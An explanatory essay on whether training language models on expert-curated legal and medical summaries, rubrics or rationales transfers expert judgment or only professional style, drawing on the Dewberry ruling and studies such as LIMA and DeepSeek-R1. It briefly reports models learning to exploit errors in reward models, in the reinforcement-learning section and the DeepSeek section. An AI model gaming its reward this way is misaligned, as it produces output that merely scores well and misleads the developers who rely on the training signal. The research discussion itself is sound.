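# Does training on expert-curated summaries transfer expert judgment to models?

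## Expert judgment and the forms in which a model is given it

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers adjust the model with smaller, more carefully chosen material so that it answers questions and carries out tasks well. Some of this material comes from lay annotators, whom many studies call crowdworkers. They are paid to label data and have no professional training in its subject. Developers also pay doctors, lawyers and other professionals to select, summarize, score and explain documents. They hope the model will acquire expert judgment, meaning the ability to make good decisions in a profession's new cases, including what matters, what to leave out and what is good enough.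 The model may instead acquire only the professional's manner. The result could depend on the form in which the model receives the expertise.

### One ruling in four versions

A US Supreme Court decision of February 2025 shows how the forms differ. Dewberry Engineers sued Dewberry Group, an unrelated company also in real estate, for infringing its trademark on the name Dewberry. The developer John Dewberry owned the Group and about 30 separately incorporated affiliates, which owned the buildings and collected the rent while the Group provided services to them. On paper, the Group lost money while the affiliates earned tens of millions of dollars. Federal trademark law entitles a winning plaintiff to the "defendant's profits", and the trial court included the affiliates' profits in its award of nearly $43 million. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award, ruling that only the Group's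 profits could count because the Engineers had sued only the Group.

The full opinion, available in Justia's *Dewberry Group, Inc. v. Dewberry Engineers Inc.* (2025), is raw text, meaning the original document with no selection or comment added for training. Information Charlottesville's *U.S. Supreme Court throws out $43 million damages award against Dewberry firm* (2025), a local news story, is a lay summary. The lawyer's summary is the syllabus, which the Reporter of Decisions, a court official, writes and prints ahead of the opinion. Wagner (2013), a former Reporter, explains in *How Not to Write a Syllabus* that the job is to reduce the opinion to its essence and then get the approval of the Justice who wrote it. The syllabus is an expert-curated summary because a professional has chosen what to keep and how to state it.

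A fourth version would add a rationale, which is an expert's written reasons for such choices. The syllabus has none, but a lawyer might write, for instance, that the summary must include the questions the Court left open because they show the limits of the holding.

| Information | Raw ruling | Lay summary | Lawyer's summary | Lawyer's summary with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the defendant's own profits count | yes | yes | yes | yes |
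| The Engineers did not sue the affiliates | yes | loosely | yes | yes |
| Companies with one owner are still separate in law, with exceptions | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Three questions the Court left open | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The Group broke an earlier settlement | yes | yes | no | no |
| The trial court found bad faith | yes | no | no | no |
| The value of an unfinished local hotel | no | yes | no | no |
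| Why the writer kept or dropped a point | no | no | no | yes |

The lawyer's summary contains no fact about the dispute that isn't in the ruling. It adds selection. Selection here means any expert choice that can be recorded without words, such as a label, a score, a ranking or a decision to keep a passage. The Reporter left out the bad faith, though it makes the better story, and kept the open questions, which a lawyer with a similar client will need. Some of this selection is already in the raw text, since judges are experts too. Justice Kagan, for example, ends the opinion by stating how little the Court has decided. A model that reads enough rulings might learn to look for such passages on its own.

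Written reasons can make explicit which parts of a document matter most, even when those parts are short. Bhattacharya, Poddar and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge for Extractive Summarization of Legal Case Documents*, asked law experts in India what a case summary should contain. The experts ranked the final judgment first and the legal issue second, ahead of the facts, with the parties' arguments last. In the study's 50 Indian Supreme Court documents, the final judgment made up 2.9% of the sentences and the issue 1.2%. Many of the automatic summarizers tested represented both poorly.

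### Three routes into a model

The simplest route is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer would show the model the Dewberry ruling and gradually raise the probability it gives to each next word the Reporter wrote. After a few thousand examples, the model's output resembles the experts' in format, phrasing and structure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, argues that the method can do no more than this, because the model copies the expert's steps without learning why they were good or what to do when no example fits.

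Another route uses only the expert's choices. For example, a lawyer reads two summaries of the same ruling and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which scores outputs so that the preferred ones tend to score higher (a formula given later relates the gap in scores to the probability of the choice). In reinforcement learning, the main model then writes many summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes summaries like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, unlike in fine-tuning, the signal applies to a whole response instead of the next word and covers what to avoid as well as what to produce. But the score is at best a proxy for what people want, and a model can learn to exploit its errors.

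Reinforcement learning can also use a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 answers to each question. A language model acting as a judge then graded the answers against criteria specific to that question. In one variant, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

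A rubric for Dewberry might give credit for the rule about the defendant's own profits (essential), the open questions (important) and the size of the award (optional), and penalize any claim that affiliates' profits can never matter (pitfall). The news story meets every criterion except the second and would score 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76, while the syllabus would score 1. A rubric conveys the expert's judgment through the choice of criteria and weights, so it leaves out whatever the expert could not put into words.

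### What counts as transfer

Expert judgment has transferred when a trained model's decisions on new cases move closer to the expert's, for reasons that still hold when surface cues change. Suppose a client wants to sue a hotel manager for copying its brand. The manager books no profit, while sister companies that own the hotels earn millions. After Dewberry, the law firm Reed Smith (2025) told its clients that naming all relevant parties as defendants is crucial. Without being told this, a model with a lawyer's judgment would ask whether the client also has a claim against the owners, and would warn that the Court left other ways of reaching their profits undecided. A model that had only learned to pair "affiliates" with "profits do not count" would be right about Dewberry but mislead this client.

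That pairing is a shortcut, a surface feature that correlates with good answers in the training data and that the model learns instead of judgment. Length and professional tone are more common shortcuts.

Tone matters most here because a model that sounds professional is easy to mistake for one that judges well. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of tone with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. In one pair, for example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 such pairs. On jargon, reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. This may come from the training data, where annotators had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of cases when only one of the two contained it, a slight preference that the models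 seem to have turned into a rule.

A model can even apply the manner of its training answers to the wrong field. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), a model trained on answers from an engineers' forum treated cooking as a physical process of heat and fat, and the judge still rated its reply helpful.

Knowing more facts is different from having better judgment. A model can learn to recite the size of the Dewberry award without getting any better at advising the hotel client. A test can isolate judgment by including every relevant fact in the question, so that the model only has to make the decision. Higher scores don't necessarily reflect more knowledge, either. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), which fine-tuned small models to choose among given options, found that the training aligned the output format and sharpened the models' choices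 but could not supply world knowledge missing from pretraining. The smallest model's accuracy at sorting banking queries still rose from 22.2% to 60.5%, which the study attributes largely to learning the required format.

A model may also match the scoring habits of one panel. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adapted a model separately to each of nine experts who had scored business proposals. Before any training, the model gave exactly the same score as one expert in 34% of cases and as another in 9%. Fine-tuning left agreement with the first expert unchanged and raised agreement with the second to 46%. Some of that increase may reflect real insight into proposals, but a model could also achieve it by learning that this expert rarely gives high marks, which would be useless to anyone else. Distinguishing the two requires testing the model against experts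 who supplied none of the training data.

### Measuring agreement

All of these tests need a measure of how close two sets of decisions are. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It flatters them, because graders who mostly say yes will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

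Suppose two graders assess the same 100 answers, each passes 70, and they agree on 80. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If each grader instead passes 90 answers and they agree on 82, raw agreement is higher, but chance agreement is also 0.82, so kappa is zero. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that related measures handle more than two graders, and that not everyone accepts the thresholds behind the customary labels for kappa values, such as "moderate" or "substantial".

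Researchers compare models with experts, and experts with each other, because professional work seldom has an answer key. In law, even the outcome of a case is a poor substitute because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practicing lawyers compare pieces of AI-written legal work produced at three intended levels of quality. A lawyer's choice between two levels matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A model that agreed with a single lawyer 70% of the time on such work would do about as well as the lawyer's colleagues.

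Graders can agree and still be wrong, because they may all be responding to the same surface cue. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the better work was usually longer. When they regenerated the weaker piece to reverse which one was longer, they estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. This doesn't prove bias, because the estimate assumes that extra length helps good work as much as brevity hurts it, and thorough legal work may need more words.

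Dewberry is a clearer example. The trial judge and the majority of the appeals panel agreed on the $43 million award. Anyone scoring the judges by their agreement with colleagues would have marked Judge Quattlebaum's dissent as the error, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the majority's approach. Official summaries can also be wrong. Wagner recounts that in 1906 the Court refused to let the federal government rely on the syllabus of an earlier decision because the Reporter had misread the decision's scope.

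For the same reason, agreement between experts is a questionable upper limit on model performance, as James also warns. A model that correctly identified something the panel had missed would score lower for it.

### The comparison that would answer the question

A controlled experiment would train four copies of the same model on different versions of the same rulings: the raw text, lay summaries, lawyers' summaries, and lawyers' summaries with reasons. If the copy trained on lay summaries beat the one trained on raw text, condensing alone would account for some of the benefit. A further gain from the lawyers' summaries would suggest that professional selection helps, and a further gain from adding reasons would suggest that the reasons help too. The experiment needs decisions newer than the model's pretraining data. Dewberry would be a poor choice, since current models were probably trained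 on both the opinion and the syllabus.

Keeping the amount of text equal is difficult because a ruling is many times longer than its summary. Length itself also affects performance. When *LLM-as-Jev* increased training on short texts alone, correct predictions on long documents fell from 23 to 17. One solution is to give all four copies the full rulings and then the same number of additional words. The raw-text copy would get repeated passages, and the others would get summaries. The copy whose summaries omit reasons would need neutral filler to make up the difference. The lay writers should also get the same brief as the lawyers. The Charlottesville reporter was writing for neighbors of the unfinished hotel, so that story differs from the syllabus because of its audience as well as the writer's training.

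The training method must also stay the same across the four copies. Gunjal and colleagues report results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The score was 20.4% after fine-tuning on expert answers and 34.8% after reinforcement learning against human-written rubrics. Both the form of the expertise and the training method differed, and the test itself used rubrics, so the gap cannot be attributed to either difference alone.

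The test would use new disputes with all the facts supplied, some designed so that the familiar pattern leads to the wrong advice, as with the hotel owners. In other items, the model would choose between a short, plain, sound answer and a long, polished, bad one. Lawyers who had written none of the training summaries would grade the results without knowing which copy of the model produced them. For comparison, they would also answer the same disputes and grade one another's answers.

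## Three views of what expert supervision teaches

Researchers would predict different results for such an experiment. Some expect the lawyers' summaries to help because a capable model can work out an expert's standard from a modest number of examples. Others expect the model to sound more like a lawyer but give no better advice. A third group agrees that a model can learn judgment but sees little need to hire lawyers, since votes, measured outcomes or another model's evaluations might teach it equally well. These groups tend to draw on different tasks, from grading diagnoses to solving equations, which explains some of the disagreement.

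### A standard revealed by choices

The optimistic view is that a large model needs an expert only to indicate which standard to apply. The model has already trained on vast numbers of rulings, textbooks and case reports, and it could summarize Dewberry for a lawyer, a journalist or a hotel guest. Indicating the right standard may take very little information. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so ten verdicts can single out one of 2^10 = 1,024 candidate standards if each rules out half of those left. Ten verdicts could not teach trademark law from scratch, so the argument works only if the right standard is already among the model's candidates.

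In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) make this case about physicians who grade answers to clinical questions. When leading models had only the published rubric, their scores often differed from the physicians' and from one another's. The physicians' scores must therefore reflect something the rubric leaves out, such as how much credit a nearly correct diagnosis deserves. The researchers conclude that a model can learn a panel's "latent preferences". Their grading model, PrecepTron, did so from 2 to 46 cases per task. They suspect that a short, light round of fine-tuning works because it cannot move the model far from what it learned earlier. If they are right, a hospital could swap one panel's preferences for another's, such as generalists' for specialists'.

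The researchers use the word "preferences", which is more modest than "judgment", and acknowledge that their model inherits the panel's biases and does not check whether the panel was right. For example, a model that had learned the preferences of the lower-court judges in Dewberry would have approved the $43 million award.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, put more weight on the criteria that experts write. They work for Surge AI, which sells expert-made training data, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric writer who took the request literally would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, and reinforcement learning would then teach the model to ignore context. Surge's writers therefore read several model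 answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before they write criteria. On this account, experts contribute mainly by recognizing intent. The researchers believe that models tend to miss intent when they write rubrics, and cite another group's finding of a 27-point accuracy gap between human-written and model-written rubrics.

They also explain why a small number of examples might be enough. Each of their prompts comes with 10 to 40 criteria. A response that meets 28 of 30 scores higher than one that meets 15, so the model can learn from the difference even when neither response passes outright. Experts can also adjust the difficulty, which matters because a model learns nothing from a task it always or never passes. A small model trained on about 900 of these prompts improved on tests written by other groups. However, the researchers did not train a second model on criteria from lay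 writers. Business writing and scheduling made up 61% of the training prompts, and a careful person without professional training might have written good criteria for many of those.

### The manner without the judgment

Doubts about teaching expertise are older than language models. The philosopher Michael Polanyi opened a 1962 paper by observing that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". The more famous version, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his later book *The Tacit Dimension*, as *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* notes.

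In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi argued that people grasp a whole by relying on details they are not attending to, and that attending to those details disrupts the skill. A batter who looks at the bat misses the ball. Someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to its sound loses its meaning. Recognition works the same way. British police used a file of 550 facial features to help witnesses assemble a suspect's likeness, but the resulting picture was only one clue among others. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but Polanyi considered this knowledge useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside.

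He accepted that people pass on skills by example, but he denied that the example contains the whole lesson. The learner has to work out the rest, and one who succeeds has "discovered for himself something we have not been able to tell him". This is a stronger objection to learning from experts' written reasons than to learning from their choices. A skeptic who extends it to choices must also claim that a model cannot make the effort that a medical student makes. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. After a study of mathematics tutoring, they argue that a model can infer from experts' behavior what the experts fail to put into words.

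Engineers ran into the problem in the 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules collected from specialists. Some could diagnose infections or configure complex equipment, but expert systems never became common. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a retrospective on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, attributes this mainly to the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the difficulty of building a specialist's knowledge into a program. The engineers' methods may have been partly to blame. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of those methods, found that builders often overvalued textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solved problems.

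The comparison with current training is only partly fair. An expert system could use only what someone could state as a rule, while a language model can also learn from experts' decisions. But a developer who asks lawyers for rubrics and rationales is again collecting what they can state.

Experts may also state reasons that are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. *Telling More Than We Can Know* also discusses a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Many solved the problem only after the experimenter casually set one cord swinging, but fewer than a third reported using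 this hint. When the experimenter had first given a useless hint, people credited that one instead.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice often rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause it, not on any memory of how they made it. Their explanations are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Anyone buying rationales from experts may therefore get inaccurate ones. As the previous section described, lawyers who compared pieces of legal work tended to prefer the longer one. A lawyer who chose a summary partly for its length might sincerely say they chose it for its analysis.

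Even then, the stated reason could be worth teaching, because a lawyer's theory of what makes a good summary may be correct even if it didn't drive that particular choice. The theory would mislead a developer who wants to reproduce the lawyer's decisions, but not necessarily one who wants good summaries.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the 1977 paper's review of earlier research selective and argued that its experiments may reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenters expected. Ericsson and Simon, whom *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes, defended verbal reports in 1984 as "a rich source of data" when combined with other evidence. Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions were no better than the participants'. Most participants were shoppers or students,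 whereas professionals practice explaining their decisions to colleagues, which may make their reasons more accurate or only more fluent.

### Two claims from 2023, and what came later

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended these doubts to language models. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. In 43% of cases, they judged its answer at least as good as that of GPT-4, the leading model of the time. It also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

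These results show that a small set of examples can have a large effect, but they don't isolate the effect of expertise. The prompts were mostly everyday requests, and the judges were lay people. The researchers also tested the value of good examples by training a smaller model on either filtered or unfiltered answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale. But the filter favored answers with many votes and removed those that were short or in the first person, so it selected for both quality and style.

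Mehta and colleagues cite the hypothesis in support of expert data, because a few good examples can bring out a capability the model already has. A skeptic can cite it to argue that an expert's examples teach only a format. Which reading is right depends on whether the model already learned the expert's judgment in pretraining, which *LIMA* did not test.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether models trained to imitate a stronger model learn its style without its abilities. They fine-tuned weaker models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of questions, taken mostly from conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal or better. But imitation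 did not improve the models' performance on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and sometimes made it worse. In one case, an imitator's answer to a technical question had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but was completely inaccurate. The researchers warn that crowdworkers without expertise or much time may miss such errors.

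Narrow imitation was far more successful. The researchers had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in one test of factual knowledge. Training on them greatly improved a model's accuracy on that test and brought it close to ChatGPT's. The study gives good reason to distrust lay ratings of fluent answers. It is weaker evidence about what a strong model would learn from a lawyer who had made the same kind of decision several hundred times, because the teacher was a chatbot and the learners were much weaker than current models.

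Later work has undermined the idea that fine-tuning teaches only manner. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that improvements in style leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving as the number grew. Performance followed a power law:

performance ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

Here b is a constant, so each doubling of the data multiplies performance by the same factor. Small models have also learned to reason by training on the answers of stronger ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that small models trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1 model outperformed the standard chat versions of the same models.

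It has also become harder to separate style from substance. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), changes that looked purely stylistic made a model more accurate. For example, starting an answer with "To find" led the model to work through the problem in steps. Learning a lawyer's habit of stating the legal issue before the facts might help a model in the same way.

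Critics of the hypothesis, Lambert among them, had argued that if a model already has a capability, its performance should level off after very little training, but often it doesn't. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the most recent defense, redefines the hypothesis in terms of how long a program must be to get a given performance out of a model. Pretrained models could already reach strong performance, but post-training made the necessary program far shorter. On this definition, a model can have an ability that is too hard to reach to be of practical use, so an expert's examples would be valuable even if they added no new ability. However, much of this later evidence comes from mathematics and similar tasks with definite answers, and deciding what a lawyer can safely leave out may not follow the same pattern.

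### Judgment without hired experts

If a model can learn judgment, its teacher may not have to be a professional. The case for lay labels is partly statistical. If lay annotators each pick the better of two legal summaries 60% of the time, the majority of 15 annotators judging independently will be right about 79% of the time. But pooling helps only with errors that the annotators don't share. If impressive jargon in the worse summary lowers each annotator's accuracy to 40%, the majority will be right only about 21% of the time. The annotators studied by Bharadwaj and colleagues shared a slight preference for jargon.

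For everyday requests, the choice of judge may hardly matter. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on 50 pairs of answers, giving half credit when only one of two judges declared a tie. Two crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time, two of the researchers agreed 78%, and GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 79%. But comparing travel itineraries requires no professional license, so these figures may not hold for legal advice.

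Votes in online communities are another source of judgments about quality. Of the 1,000 training examples in *LIMA*, 400 were Stack Exchange answers that were the top answer to their question and had a score of at least 10. The researchers trusted Reddit votes less, because witty or sarcastic comments often beat informative ones there, so they chose Reddit examples by hand. How well votes identify good answers therefore depends on what the community values. Votes may also reflect unpaid expert judgment, since experienced programmers answer and vote on programming questions.

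DeepSeek goes further and argues that human examples can hold a model back. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a model that learns to copy human reasoning has its performance "inherently capped" by the examples, and cannot explore better ways of reasoning that no human uses. The company therefore trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. It rewarded correct final answers in the required format and ignored how the model had reached them. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method compared each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

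advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers are in the right format and 4 are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and no human has to demonstrate a solution. R1-Zero's accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

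DeepSeek still found human examples useful. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single line of reasoning, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To build R1, the developers first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, more human style. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes them as saying that examples designed with human knowledge led to better performance than R1-Zero's. This suggests that human examples need not limit a model when reinforcement learning follows them.

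The harder problem is that the method needs answers a program can check, such as a number it can match against an answer key. A program has no comparable way to check whether a summary of Dewberry should mention the questions the Court left open.

For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on the judgments of its earlier model, V3, which compared each pair of answers four times with the order randomized. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and used the resulting 66,000 to train a reward model for helpfulness. It also kept the winning and losing answers comparable in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would be less likely to learn to favor long ones.

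Even so, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, having found that longer use could lead the model to exploit them. For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, it avoided learned reward models altogether. DeepSeek's practice is therefore better evidence for replacing experts with checkable outcomes than for replacing them with a model's ratings.

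### Where the views part

The three views lead to different predictions on four points.

| Disputed point | A model can learn the standard | Only the manner transfers | Substitutes suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert summaries or raw text | Summaries improve decisions by showing what matters | Summaries improve format, but not decisions on new cases | Summaries by lay people or models help about as much |
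| Expert or lay labels | Expert labels win where training changes the verdict | Both mostly teach surface preferences | Enough pooled lay labels catch up |
| Choices or reasons | Choices reveal most of the standard, and criteria clarify intent | Choices leave too much unsaid, and stated reasons may be wrong | Neither is necessary where outcomes are checkable |
| Experts or substitutes | Experts must set the standard, perhaps with few examples | Professionals must keep making the decisions | Experts are optional for much of the training |

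Someone could hold different positions for different tasks. They might believe that a model can learn to grade diagnoses as a panel does, but doubt that it can learn to advise a client.

The optimistic view assumes that a strong model has already learned a great deal from raw text, including rulings in which judges signal what matters. If so, the stronger the model, the less it may learn from a lawyer's summary. The best case for buying summaries may therefore be in fields where professionals rarely write down what they consider important.

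Who is right about labels depends on the kind of mistakes lay people make. If their errors are scattered, more annotators will help, but if they all miss the same flaw because seeing it takes training, a few experts could be more useful than any number of crowdworkers. A fair comparison would therefore need cases where lay people and experts reach different verdicts.

An expert's choice alone may not show which rule the expert followed. In the hotel example, a lawyer's verdict that the affiliates' profits do not count fits both the correct rule and the shortcut of ignoring affiliates. Adding "because the Engineers did not sue them" distinguishes the two. Without that reason, the model would need further cases in which the rule and the shortcut give different results. But a written reason can mislead if it isn't what makes the decision right, whereas a choice at least records what the expert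 did.

A developer who replaces lawyers with votes or a model judge still has to check that the resulting verdicts are sound, and in law that usually means asking lawyers. Lawyers might be needed to judge a few hundred test cases, even if they contribute nothing to the training data.

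## Do expert summaries teach more than raw text

The four-version experiment would answer this question directly, but the legal and medical studies that come closest to it provide only indirect evidence. They compared trained models with untrained programs, added raw text to expert summaries, or converted expert text into another form. None of them trained matched copies of a model, some on expert summaries and others on the full sources.

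### Judges' summaries as training targets

Germany's Federal Court of Justice often publishes a ruling with guiding principles, a few sentences in which the judges summarise the decision. Like the Dewberry syllabus, these are expert-curated summaries, and more people read them than read the rulings. Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation*, collected 5,081 civil cases and fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,550 of them. The court's reasons averaged about 6,800 tokens (words or parts of words) and the principles about 235, so the model had to learn to cut the text by more than 96%. The judges had lifted the principles directly from the ruling in only 77 cases, so the model could rarely match them by copying.

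The researchers also trained a second version of the model on the same rulings, with tags around references to statutes, court decisions and legal literature. For comparison, they used LexRank, an untrained program that extracts a document's most central sentences. Five legally trained co-authors then compared summaries of 60 other rulings with the judges' own principles. Three of them assessed each summary, and the majority decided its rating.

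| Share of summaries that | LexRank | Trained model | Trained model with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover every legal point | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Cover at least three-quarters of the points | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| Contain only necessary information | 2% | 23% | 20% |
| Make no error in legal reasoning | 85% | 82% | 80% |

The trained models were better at selecting what mattered but no better at stating the law correctly. LexRank had an advantage in correctness because it copies the court's sentences. Some of the ratings are also not very reliable. In an earlier trial of the same criteria, the reviewers' agreement (multi-rater kappa) was 0.43 on whether a summary covered most points but only 0.11 on whether its information was necessary.

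The study did not test the same language model without fine-tuning, which might also have beaten LexRank, so some of the improvement may come from the model's general ability rather than from the judges' principles. The trained models did best when the principles were short and covered one narrow area, even a difficult one such as insolvency law. They did worse when the principles combined procedure with the parties' rights and duties, perhaps because the models tended to leave out the procedure. Steffes and colleagues concluded that even the best version was not ready for practical use.

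### Whose standard the summaries follow

Even a model that imitated its training summaries perfectly would learn only the standard those summaries follow. Bhattacharya and colleagues faced this problem when they trained summarizers for Indian Supreme Court rulings. They needed thousands of examples, so they used 7,100 headnotes, short summaries available alongside the rulings. Their law experts did not consider the headnotes good enough to serve as the standard for the test, so two senior law students wrote new summaries of the 50 test rulings. The researchers describe their choice of training data as a trade-off between quantity and quality.

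They compared the trained models with a program that had seen no example summaries. It turned the experts' ranking of a ruling's parts into weights, from 128 for the final judgment down to 2 for the parties' arguments. A sentence's value depended on its weight and on simple cues, such as whether it cited a statute. The program then chose sentences to fit a length limit while maximizing

total value = sum of the values of the chosen sentences + sum of the values of the legal terms and names they contain

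It also had to include the final judgment and the issue in full. On the final judgment, its overlap with the students' summaries was 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two neural networks trained on headnotes scored 0.45 and 0.07. The networks did better on some of the longer parts. One scored 0.64 on the facts, compared with its 0.55, and the other scored 0.52 on precedents and reasoning, compared with its 0.43.

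One written instruction, to include the whole final judgment, had therefore done what thousands of examples had not. However, the people who gave the instructions came from the same law school as those who wrote the test summaries. The headnotes followed a different standard from the one that the program and the test shared. The networks might have done much better with 7,100 summaries like the ones the students wrote.

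In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues used nearly the same headnotes to train newer models that write their own sentences. They evaluated the models partly with ROUGE, a family of scores for how much of a summary's wording matches a reference. Fine-tuning on headnotes raised one model's score from 0.47 to 0.58, measured against summaries written by law graduates. Although the headnotes were second-rate summaries, they seem to have taught the model something about what lawyers include.

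But three law experts, who could consider more than word overlap, rated an untrained method, DSDR, highest. They scored summaries of five rulings from 0 to 5. DSDR, which picks the sentences that best reconstruct the rest of the document, averaged 3.9 overall, while the trained models averaged between 2.6 and 3.2. On coverage of the final judgment, DSDR scored 4.2, and the models that wrote their own sentences scored between 0.8 and 1.4.

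The experts still found much missing from DSDR's summaries, which averaged 3.1 for precedents and 1.9 for arguments. No method averaged more than 2.4 for arguments. A lawyer relying on such a summary might learn who won but not which arguments had failed.

Five rulings are too few to rank the methods reliably. Two of the three raters had told the researchers earlier that they were not very satisfied with the headnotes, so they may have marked the trained models down for imitating the headnotes well. ROUGE scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with the experts' overall ratings, so a study that reports only word overlap may show little about whether a model chose what a lawyer would choose.

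### Raw rulings before expert summaries

Raw text can also prepare a model to learn from summaries. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, Datta, Goswami and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small model, Gemma-2-2b, only on law practitioners' summaries of 3,122 Indian rulings. They trained a second copy to predict the next word in about 27,000 Indian legal documents, mainly court rulings, before giving it the same fine-tuning. A law graduate with two years' experience rated both copies' English summaries of 10 rulings on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which copy had written each summary.

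| Aspect rated | Summaries only | Raw legal text, then summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Important information | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Parties' arguments | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Statutes and precedents | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Court's reasoning | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Final ruling | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fluency | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Both copies of the model wrote fluently and reported the outcome well. Training on raw text improved the parts that lawyers had found missing from earlier models' summaries, which suggests that the model learned more than legal style. But in a parallel test with Hindi summaries and a different model, the rating for arguments fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5.

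These ratings come from one person and cover ten rulings. The second copy also had about 18 hours of training beyond the 12 hours of fine-tuning, and no copy spent the same extra time on non-legal text for comparison. For the Hindi summaries, the researchers did compare training on equal amounts of English rulings, Hindi rulings and a mixture. All three improved word overlap, and the mixture helped most.

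The study shows that raw text can add to expert summaries, but a developer deciding whether to pay for summaries needs to know whether they add to raw text. Testing that would require a third copy of the model, trained on raw rulings alone. Current models have also read far more law in pretraining than Gemma-2-2b, so another 27,000 documents might help them less.

### Guidelines turned into decisions

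Clinical guidelines condense a large body of medical evidence into recommendations about what to do for which patients. A model trained on guidelines learns from material that experts have selected, but the form of that material still matters. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the text of guidelines, and its average accuracy on four sets of clinical questions fell from 53.3% to 48.5%. When they instead converted the guidelines into decisions about patients and trained the model on those, accuracy rose to 58.9%.

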